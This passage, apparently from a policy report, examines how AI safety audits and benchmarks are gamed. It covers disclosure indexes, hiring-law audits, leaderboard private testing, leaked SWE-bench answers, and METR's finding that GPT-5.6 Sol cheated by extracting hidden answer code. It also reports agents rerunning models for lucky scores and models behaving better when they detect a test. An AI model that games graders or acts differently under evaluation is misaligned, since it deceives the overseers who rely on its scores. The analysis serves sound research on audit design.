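It is harder to judge whether the participants gamed the index. The researchers sent each company its draft scores and let it respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, which raised the mean score by almost ten points. For the first time, the researchers had also supplied a sample answer for every indicator, and nearly all of IBM's answers copied the format of the samples. This probably isn't gaming, because IBM's answers had content that most of its competitors withheld, including an estimate that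 its model had cost $10 million to build. Only one other company, Writer, gave such a figure.

However, the researchers did no back-check. They gave points for disclosure and could not measure most of what companies disclosed. Wan and colleagues themselves note that it is difficult for outsiders to estimate a model's cost. If a company invented such a figure, it would get the same point as a company that reported a true one. Nothing suggests that any company did this, but the false reporting by Gujarat's auditors was also discovered only when somebody repeated their measurements.

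The five large American developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. That would resemble the threshold effects Bevan and Hood describe, with the bottom of the table acting as an informal pass mark. But five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and firms of similar size with similar legal advice might score similarly anyway.

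### Scored and unscored face recognition systems

The index has no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same companies would have disclosed without it. An older set of audits has something close to one. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2017 that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji audited those three systems again, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had reduced their gaps considerably, while the Amazon and Kairos systems, which were not in the first audit, had gaps about as large as the other three had in 2017.

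This is some of the best evidence that AI companies fix a problem after an outsider publishes a score for it. If the technology had been improving everywhere, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. But the companies in the first audit were not chosen at random, and Amazon and Kairos may have lagged for other reasons. The better results also come from a known kind of test, so they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to different kinds of photographs.

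The same two companies also show the limits of naming and shaming. An audit of three competitors apparently did little to change the two companies' behavior, although its criticism was public and applied to them just as much.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to a compulsory checklist audit. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring and promotion tools have had to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results.

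The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

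Without a pass mark, an employer has less reason to manipulate the ratio, but it has a reason not to publish one, because a bad ratio could help a rejected candidate who sues. The law's definitions make it fairly easy to avoid publishing. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. A company that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight can conclude that the law does not apply, even if the score determines who gets the job in half the cases. The employer makes this decision itself and doesn't have to publish it.

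A missing audit therefore has at least three possible explanations: the employer uses no such tool, it uses one that falls outside the definition, or it is breaking the law. An outsider can't tell from the company's website which of these is true. The title of Wright, Muenster and colleagues' (2024) study of the law, *Null Compliance*, describes this problem well.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's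 staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one.

This was in effect a check on the regulator's own work. The 17 instances are only potential violations, and one company could account for more than one of them, so they do not show what share of employers break the law. But a few borderline cases cannot explain a difference of 17 to one. Anyone who relied on the department's own count would have thought the law was working almost perfectly.

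Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did little to look for violations on its own. Relying on complaints works badly because candidates have to know about a tool before they can complain about it. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, and applicants were often unaware that a tool had screened them. An employer who disclosed nothing was therefore less likely to face a complaint than one who published a poor result. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

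Employers seem to have responded to Local Law 144 mainly by avoiding it, sometimes lawfully. Those who do commission an audit can also game it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose this.

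In an invented example, 500 men and 500 women apply in each half of the year, and the tool selects 200 of the men each time.

| Period | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 150 of 500 | 0.75 |
| July to December | 190 of 500 | 0.95 |
| Whole year | 340 of 1,000 | 0.85 |

An employer could publish 0.95 by leaving out the first half of the year. That would be the fairest figure if the employer had corrected a fault in the tool at the end of June, but selective reporting if nothing had changed. A job applicant could not tell from the disclosure alone which explanation was true.

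The tests the law requires are also narrow, since they cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) call them a minimum set and say that other cities should consider demographic inclusiveness and data reliability, among other things, before copying the law. Both work for Eticas, an audit company that has developed software to produce these audits and would presumably benefit from wider ones, but the law itself confirms the gap. The gap alone isn't evidence of narrowing, which would require showing that employers checked for disability bias less often once they had to check for the other kinds.

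### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines and avoids some of New York's difficulties. The European Commission designates the largest services by name, so a company cannot decide for itself that it is out of scope. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for regular independent audits.

The auditors examine a wide range of duties, including a platform's duty to assess and reduce the serious risks its service creates for society. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) explains that the audit also covers promises the company has made voluntarily, such as those under codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Because these promises become audit criteria, a company has some reason to promise less.

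Under the Act, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), every audit ends in one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The report must also describe the methods, the main findings and any interests the auditor must declare. This is more informative than a bare pass, but the opinion covers only whether the company complied with its duties. A platform could thoroughly assess the risks to teenagers, receive a positive opinion on that duty and still run a service that harms them. Power's warning about auditors who check a system instead of its results applies here almost unchanged.

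Large accounting firms have done much of the auditing. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites EY's audits of Google Search and Pinterest, and Pinterest published its audit report with redactions. Since the platforms pay for their own audits, the incentives resemble those of Gujarat's old system more than its reformed one.

An auditor's opinion alone cannot show whether a platform has gamed the criteria or improved, because there is no second measurement of the same conduct to compare it with. The Commission could supply one, since it investigates platforms itself. In 2024, for example, it opened formal proceedings against the shopping site Temu. If its investigators often found serious breaches of duties that an auditor had just given a positive opinion on, that would be evidence that auditors were too lenient. But the Commission presumably investigates platforms it already suspects, so the breaches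 it finds may not be typical.

### Private tests before a public ranking

Developers care about their rank on public leaderboards because a high rank can attract customers and investors. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers to the same question and asking which they prefer. It measures general appeal, not safety, and no law depends on it, but it shows how some frontier developers act when a published number matters to them.

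Singh and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, publish the result of one and withdraw the rest. Meta tested the most, with 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many results raises a score even if every version is equally good. If each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating among 27 equally good versions will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice, some versions will be better than others. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated version will score about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will be luck.

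The practice is therefore part improvement and part gaming. A company could reasonably build 27 versions, ask users to help it choose, and release the one they like best. But the companies did not disclose these tests, so readers who took the published rating for the result of a single trial were misled about how much of it was luck. Singh and colleagues also found that only a handful of providers benefited, though a leaderboard's operators could argue that private testing is fair if every developer may do it. A remedy would be to discard the private votes and rate the chosen version only on votes cast after its release, which would remove the 14 points due to luck and keep those due to real improvement.

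New votes would not remove the other advantage that Singh and colleagues describe, which is access to the site's data. They estimate that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. In their experiments, even limited extra data from the site could more than double a model's score on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions. A model that has learned what the site's visitors like will keep winning their votes, even if it hasn't become more useful to anyone else. Singh and colleagues conclude that the companies were fitting their models to the site instead of improving them generally. If they are right, this is gaming that luck can't explain, and it is close to test-directed training.

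### An honesty ceiling that xAI set for itself

Developers also write fixed criteria for themselves. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. One was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from an internal test set the company had developed with SecureBio. This condition is very close to the refusal item on the invented checklist, which requires 95% refusals. The other was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test.

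MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. It counts as a lie if a model knows that a product is unsafe but assures a customer that it is fine because it was instructed to make a sale. The public version has 1,000 scenarios, so a model could lie in 499 of them and still meet xAI's condition.

xAI set a weak standard for a company that says deception may raise the risk of losing control of AI. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks of that kind. xAI acknowledges in the framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

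A generous ceiling also does little to distinguish models whose results are close to it. With 1,000 independent questions and a true rate near 50%, chance alone can move a single result by about 3 percentage points either way, or put two equally honest models 4 points apart.

LLM Stats' *MASK*, a page that collects published results, lists xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking at 0.510 but does not make clear whether this is the share of honest or dishonest answers. The model was one point over the 50% ceiling on dishonest answers if the score is the dishonest share, and one point under if it is the honest share. These readings lead to opposite decisions about release, even though the one-point distance from the ceiling is smaller than the random error in either case.

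Small changes in how a company runs the test can have a larger effect than this. *The MASK Benchmark*, which describes the test, reports that instructing models always to be honest improved honesty by about 12%, though the models still lied in many cases. xAI says in its framework that it gives its models such an instruction. The benefit may be real for people who use the model with that instruction in place, but the score may not apply when a business replaces it with its own.

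xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using a modified version of MASK, so rates from that version can't be compared directly with earlier models' rates or with a ceiling set for the original. xAI disclosed the change and may have had good reasons for it, such as repairing badly written questions. But the same company chose the test, set the limit, ran the model and changed the questions. It also revises the framework and issued a newer version in June 2026 (xAI, 2026), so the August 2025 condition may no longer apply.

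None of this proves that xAI gamed its own standard, and a company that can set its limit at 50% has little need to game it. The case better illustrates what may happen under the White House accord, or under Illinois's law if auditors there adopt developers' own frameworks as their criteria.

Other companies have changed their own standards too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, and no company scored above C+ in the July 2026 edition. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments. Some old commitments may have been unworkable. But a company that weakens a promise before it would have to break it is never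 counted as having broken it. No hospital could use this form of avoidance under the star ratings.

### Safety work that nobody scored

All of this evidence concerns work that somebody scored. No published study appears to have tracked how AI companies handled unscored work after someone began scoring them against a checklist. Narrowing in the industry has therefore been neither shown nor ruled out, and the best evidence about it still comes from studies of doctors and teachers.

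The transparency index could support a modest version of the British research on family doctors. When the researchers rewrote the list for 2025, they dropped the indicators on whether a developer justifies its actions against users who break its rules and whether those users can appeal. They could now check whether companies still publish this information. A sharp fall since 2024, relative to the nine unchanged indicators, would suggest that companies had published it to earn points. The researchers could also run the opposite test on the 55 new indicators, using archived web pages to see what companies disclosed about those subjects before anyone scored them.

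That would still measure disclosure, not safety. To tell whether a checklist narrowed a developer's safety work, a researcher would need to know how many people and how much computing power the developer gave to each kind of testing before and after the checklist appeared. The 2025 index has nine questions about computing, including one on how companies divide computing power among their teams, and OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine.

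## How AI models respond to known tests

Test-directed training and evaluation awareness, unlike selective reporting, change a score by changing what the model does. Coding tests give the clearest evidence about training because researchers can check whether a model had already learned the answer.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A published test can end up in training data by accident because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code. If Harm-500, the invented refusal test, were online, a developer might collect its requests, forum posts about them, or translations that a filter for the exact English wording would miss. Developers can also write near copies of the requests on purpose.

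SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an older collection. Each comes from a real fault in open-source software. A model reads a description of the fault and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the repair. But the original programmers' repairs and the release notes describing them are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two defects, the first of which is leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description.

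The second defect is faulty questions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not specified.

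Leaks raise scores, while tests that reject correct repairs lower them. The two interact, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that rejects other correct ones. A model could pass one problem only by adding a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from a later version of the software. A skilled programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed.

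Nearly impossible questions can help detect leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test. This is only a rough estimate of how much leakage inflated the score, because the model may have guessed some of the 31, and its memory may also have helped with problems that had no faults.

If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the test had almost no room left to measure improvement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer leaks and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

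OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Software engineers had judged 249 tasks broken, while a review that relied more on AI agents had found 200. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Some prompts left out requirements or misled the model.

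The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top-scoring model passed 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 69 tasks. The model may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have memorized them.

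OpenAI competes on these tests, so it is not a neutral judge of them. However, it had itself selected the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and its own models were among those that had memorised answers.

### One model, three time horizons

A model can also raise its score during a test by exploiting how the test is graded. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

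According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A model that completed 90% of the one-hour tasks, 50% of the eight-hour tasks and 30% of the longest ones would have a time horizon of eight hours.

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

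| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below 50%. Under the other two rules, the model's time horizon is longer than the tasks, and METR has to estimate it from few or no harder tasks.

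METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have completed honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding loopholes, and the resulting 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts removes all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because any it missed counts as an honest success. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

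METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks. Because its own measurement had failed, the outside evaluator had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

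### From coding tests to safety tests

Coding tests show that answers leak into training data and that models exploit graders, even when the results matter to the developer's reputation. These tests can't show how much the same behaviour would inflate a safety score.

A leaked answer to a coding test gives a model a program it may not have been able to write. Any model can already produce a refusal, so a leaked copy of a refusal test such as Harm-500 would instead let it identify which requests are scored.

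A pass also means less on a safety test than on a capability test. If a model writes a working program without cheating, that proves it can write the program, but a model that refuses a harmful request during a test might still comply with the same request in another setting.

Some safety tests measure dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A low score on these is reassuring, so a developer has no reason to train on the answers, and leaked answers would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The worry is that the model will score below its ability. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that a person could instruct a model to underperform, or that the model might do so unprompted.

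### Training on a safety test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which training aimed at a test failed to generalise. The test was a set of fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the bad behaviour.

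Training on about 10,000 responses that refused to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the original test from 22% to 15%. With responses that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of the model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them.

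A different kind of training did improve the model's results in the wider audit as well as on the test. The researchers wrote conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, yet they produced about the same improvement on it with roughly one twenty-eighth of the data. The researchers suspect that this training taught the model ethical reasoning as well as the right answers.

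The largest study of this question, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents as the researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included deception, bias and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals). The agents proposed a training method, received a score on several public tests and tried again. They knew the names of those tests but could not see the questions, and they did not know that there was also a held-out test.

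The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new model had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.70 closed half the gap to 1.00. The researchers combined the results of several tests using a geometric mean, so an agent could not make up for failing one test by doing very well on the others. Closing 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third gave a combined score of zero.

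For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The methods chosen for further testing mostly did better in longer conversations invented by an AI auditor, and kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

The gains did not carry over when the agents worked towards a single test:

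| Test the agents worked towards | Share of the gap closed on that test | Result on tests they did not work towards |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 70.9% | 11.9% worse on one, 2.0% of the gap closed on another |
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Average score almost unchanged |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Average score almost unchanged |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Average score almost unchanged |

The first row shows one team's winning method, and the other percentages are medians across agents. None of the agents had seen the questions, but being scored repeatedly on the same test was enough to produce narrow gains. A developer that can submit its model to a secret test many times could therefore fit the model to that test without any leak.

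The last three tests in the table measure resistance to harmful requests, and a model could easily improve on two of them by refusing nearly everything. The researchers rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, those methods had closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The nurse's question about safe doses shows the same problem, which the researchers avoided only because they also measured responses to harmless requests.

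Even with the successful methods, scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's rule for rejecting harmful methods could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be, even though some of the faults shared an original model. This resembles narrowing, except that the effect is inside the model rather than in how its developer assigns staff.

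Aiming for the highest score may also have helped little. In the separate audits, which rate misbehaviour from 1 to 10, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A mid-ranked method reduced this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method to 5.7. Results were similar for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each fault, and present the levelling off as an open question.

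The agents sometimes cheated too. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, and 26 of these reran the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A developer that ran Harm-500 three times and submitted the best log would be doing the same thing. Claude models did the research, checked it for cheating and carried out the audits, so they could have shared blind spots. The study also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

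Training on safety tests can therefore produce real improvement, but the evidence for this comes from training on several different tests or on material that taught the reasons for good behaviour. The refusal item on the invented checklist has a single test of 500 requests, which is closer to the conditions in which the gains failed to carry over.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

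Training on tests might also teach a model to recognise them. As of May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like its blackmail test. Both clearly showed awareness of being tested, according to the passage Willison quotes, but so did Claude Opus 4.6, which did not have this training.

Evaluation awareness is verbalised if the model mentions the test in its answer or its reasoning, and unverbalised if researchers can find it only in the model's internal activity. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes both from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. An invariant model could recognise every test and still get an accurate score.

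The simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model says it is being tested. This count must be compared with the same count in real use, because a model that called everything a test would get a perfect score without being able to tell tests from real use. In a study of six OpenAI models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts at a safety test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In comparable real use, they wrongly said so in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases.

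Internal measurements, such as the pattern that Heidari and colleagues linked to tests, are less direct. When the researchers shifted a model's activity towards the "test" end of this pattern, the model became more likely to mention being evaluated. The effect varied in size between models, and large shifts damaged the models' general performance.

Anthropic now uses evidence from models' internal activity in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of the test was connected to a particular choice it made. cheema reports that 43% of transcripts reached that threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

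However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The 43% could include transcripts where the model behaved better because of the test and others where it behaved worse. A reader can't tell whether to raise or lower the model's safety score, or by how much.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI says its models get better at this with each generation. They detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. Later models may recognize a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones, so a fixed test can lose its value even if nobody leaks it.

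### Recognising a test and passing it

The safety test in Hsu and Arnesen's study measured whether models respected warnings while working. All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse on the test than in comparable real use. An auditor who assumed that models behave better when they know they are being tested would have adjusted the scores in the wrong direction.

Success seemed to depend on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. A model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick and ignored it. The attempts may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers say they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

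Experiments that vary what a model is told about a test give stronger evidence of cause. In one, described in a forum thread started by Ivanov, researchers hid false labels in tasks they gave to GPT-5. The model refused more often when a task was labelled as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, or as one where refusal was the desired behaviour. Its final answers rarely mentioned the label.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports another test, which compared a task with a tempting shortcut to the same task with an added sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a few days, and the author calls it very tentative.

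On the author's wider benchmark of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 exploited unintended grading flaws in an ordinary coding task. The author's impression was that, outside the artificial traps, it lied and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, a buyer who relied on the benchmark would have overestimated Fable 5.2's honesty.

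*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model built to produce a particular marker in its output in response to signs of a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a model that is already in use. Since researchers deliberately trained the model to produce the marker, the result is better evidence about how to study evaluation awareness than about how ordinary models behave.

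### Habit or intent

A model can behave differently in tests without trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards answers that a grader rates highly, so a model may learn to respond to cues about which answers those are. GPT-5's response to the false labels fits this explanation.

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, provide further support. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models trained to be more sycophantic also became better at detecting signs of a test. In one model, GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening internal features related to sycophancy increased awareness of tests about as much as strengthening features related to scheming.

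This shows that a habit of pleasing people can produce evaluation awareness, but it doesn't rule out intent in other models. Evaluators have reported models that concealed misbehaviour or tried to get around restrictions. The poor results in Hsu and Arnesen's study don't rule out intent either, because a model trying to look safe could have misjudged what counted as safe.

An auditor should distrust the score in both cases, but the explanation affects which other scores to distrust. A habit of pleasing graders would affect tests of all kinds, including trivial ones. A model protecting its chances of release would have a reason to change its behaviour only on tests that could affect those chances. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by hinting that a test rewards something harmless, such as short answers, and seeing whether the model's answers become shorter.

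## What could repair or replace a fixed checklist

An auditor who no longer trusts a published score can change the questions, change who asks them, or ask the developer for an argument instead of a score. These remedies address different failures. For example, new questions can reveal that a developer trained its model on the old ones, but not that it neglected work the test doesn't cover. The evidence on these remedies comes mostly from other fields and from voluntary arrangements.

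### Comparing published and fresh questions

The simplest repair keeps the checklist and adds questions the developer has not seen. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 200 published harmful requests but only 70% of 200 fresh ones. The gap is 25 percentage points, and its margin of error combines the random variation in both scores:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The 95% margin is about plus or minus 7 points, so the true gap is probably between 18 and 32 points, which is too large to be explained by luck. But the gap measures how inflated the published score is only if the two sets are equally hard, and an auditor hoping to catch the model out may have written trickier requests for the second set.

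The best way to make the sets equally difficult is to write them together. The auditor writes 400 requests, publishes 200 chosen at random and keeps the rest secret. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the 7-point margin already covers. This doesn't help with a test that is already public.

For an older test, the auditor can run both the published and fresh sets on a reference model that cannot have learned the published requests, such as one whose training ended before they appeared. If that model refuses 76% of the published requests and 70% of the fresh ones, the published set is about 6 points easier, and 19 points of the original gap remain. The margin of error grows to about 11 points because the estimate now depends on four uncertain scores instead of two. It will be smaller if the same requests are hard for both models. The reference model should do about as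 well on the fresh set as the model under audit, because a set that is 6 points easier for one model may make almost no difference to another that refuses nearly everything.

Small gaps are harder to detect. If a model refused about 95% of both sets, the margin of error would be just over 4 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 900 requests in each set. Fresh questions also become less useful with repeated testing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, AI agents fitted their methods to questions they never saw, just by receiving scores repeatedly. An auditor should therefore limit how often a developer can take the secret test, then publish the old questions and write new ones.

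The audit report should lead with the score on the fresh requests, 70%, and its range of 64% to 76%. If the pass mark is 95%, the model fails. The report should also give the score on the published requests, the gap between the two scores with its margin of error, the method for checking difficulty, the version of the model and the number of earlier attempts. Auditors should not accuse the developer of cheating on this evidence alone, because the published requests may have entered the training data by accident. Equal scores would not prove the model safe either, since it might recognise both sets as tests.

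Many evaluation reports leave out this kind of context. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed various details. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had examined, but 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for matters such as how the company had chosen and paid them. It proposes a standard card listing these details. The card is itself a checklist, and it rewards disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get full marks for review even if nobody had reviewed it, as long as it explained why.

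### When the test procedure is faulty

A gap between two scores can also come from a mistake by the auditor. *Auditing the Audit*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies five faults that can change or reverse an audit's conclusion without any gaming:

- A program that should reword the questions fails to do so and gives no warning. The model's answers stay the same, so the auditor wrongly concludes that rewording doesn't affect them.
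- A text-matching rule misreads the answers. For example, it might count "I cannot stress this enough" as a refusal because of the first two words.
- The scoring program departs from the benchmark's own rules.
- The auditor estimates uncertainty by resampling the results but separates pairs that belong together, such as a model's answers to two versions of the same question. This makes the margin of error wrong.
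- The measure does not suit that type of benchmark.

The paper reports a self-audit of five safety benchmarks on two open models. None of the ten combinations met its six-point standard for a confirmed result. The evidence was too weak to rely on, though some of the ten conclusions may still be right. The self-audit is too small to show how common such faults are elsewhere.

In the worked example, a grading error alone could explain the gap between the two sets. If the grading program had misread 50 refusals in the fresh set as answers, the correct score there would be 95%, the same as on the other set. Having people read a sample of the answers from both sets is an easy way to check for this.

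### Criteria drawn by lot

Even when the questions change, the developer still knows which qualities the auditor will examine. Bevan and Hood suggest hiding some of this information too. An inspector would publish the rules for choosing criteria, but reveal the chosen criteria only after the inspection. They compare this to a lottery, where players can know the rules but not the winning numbers. Similarly, drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on or what speed triggers it.

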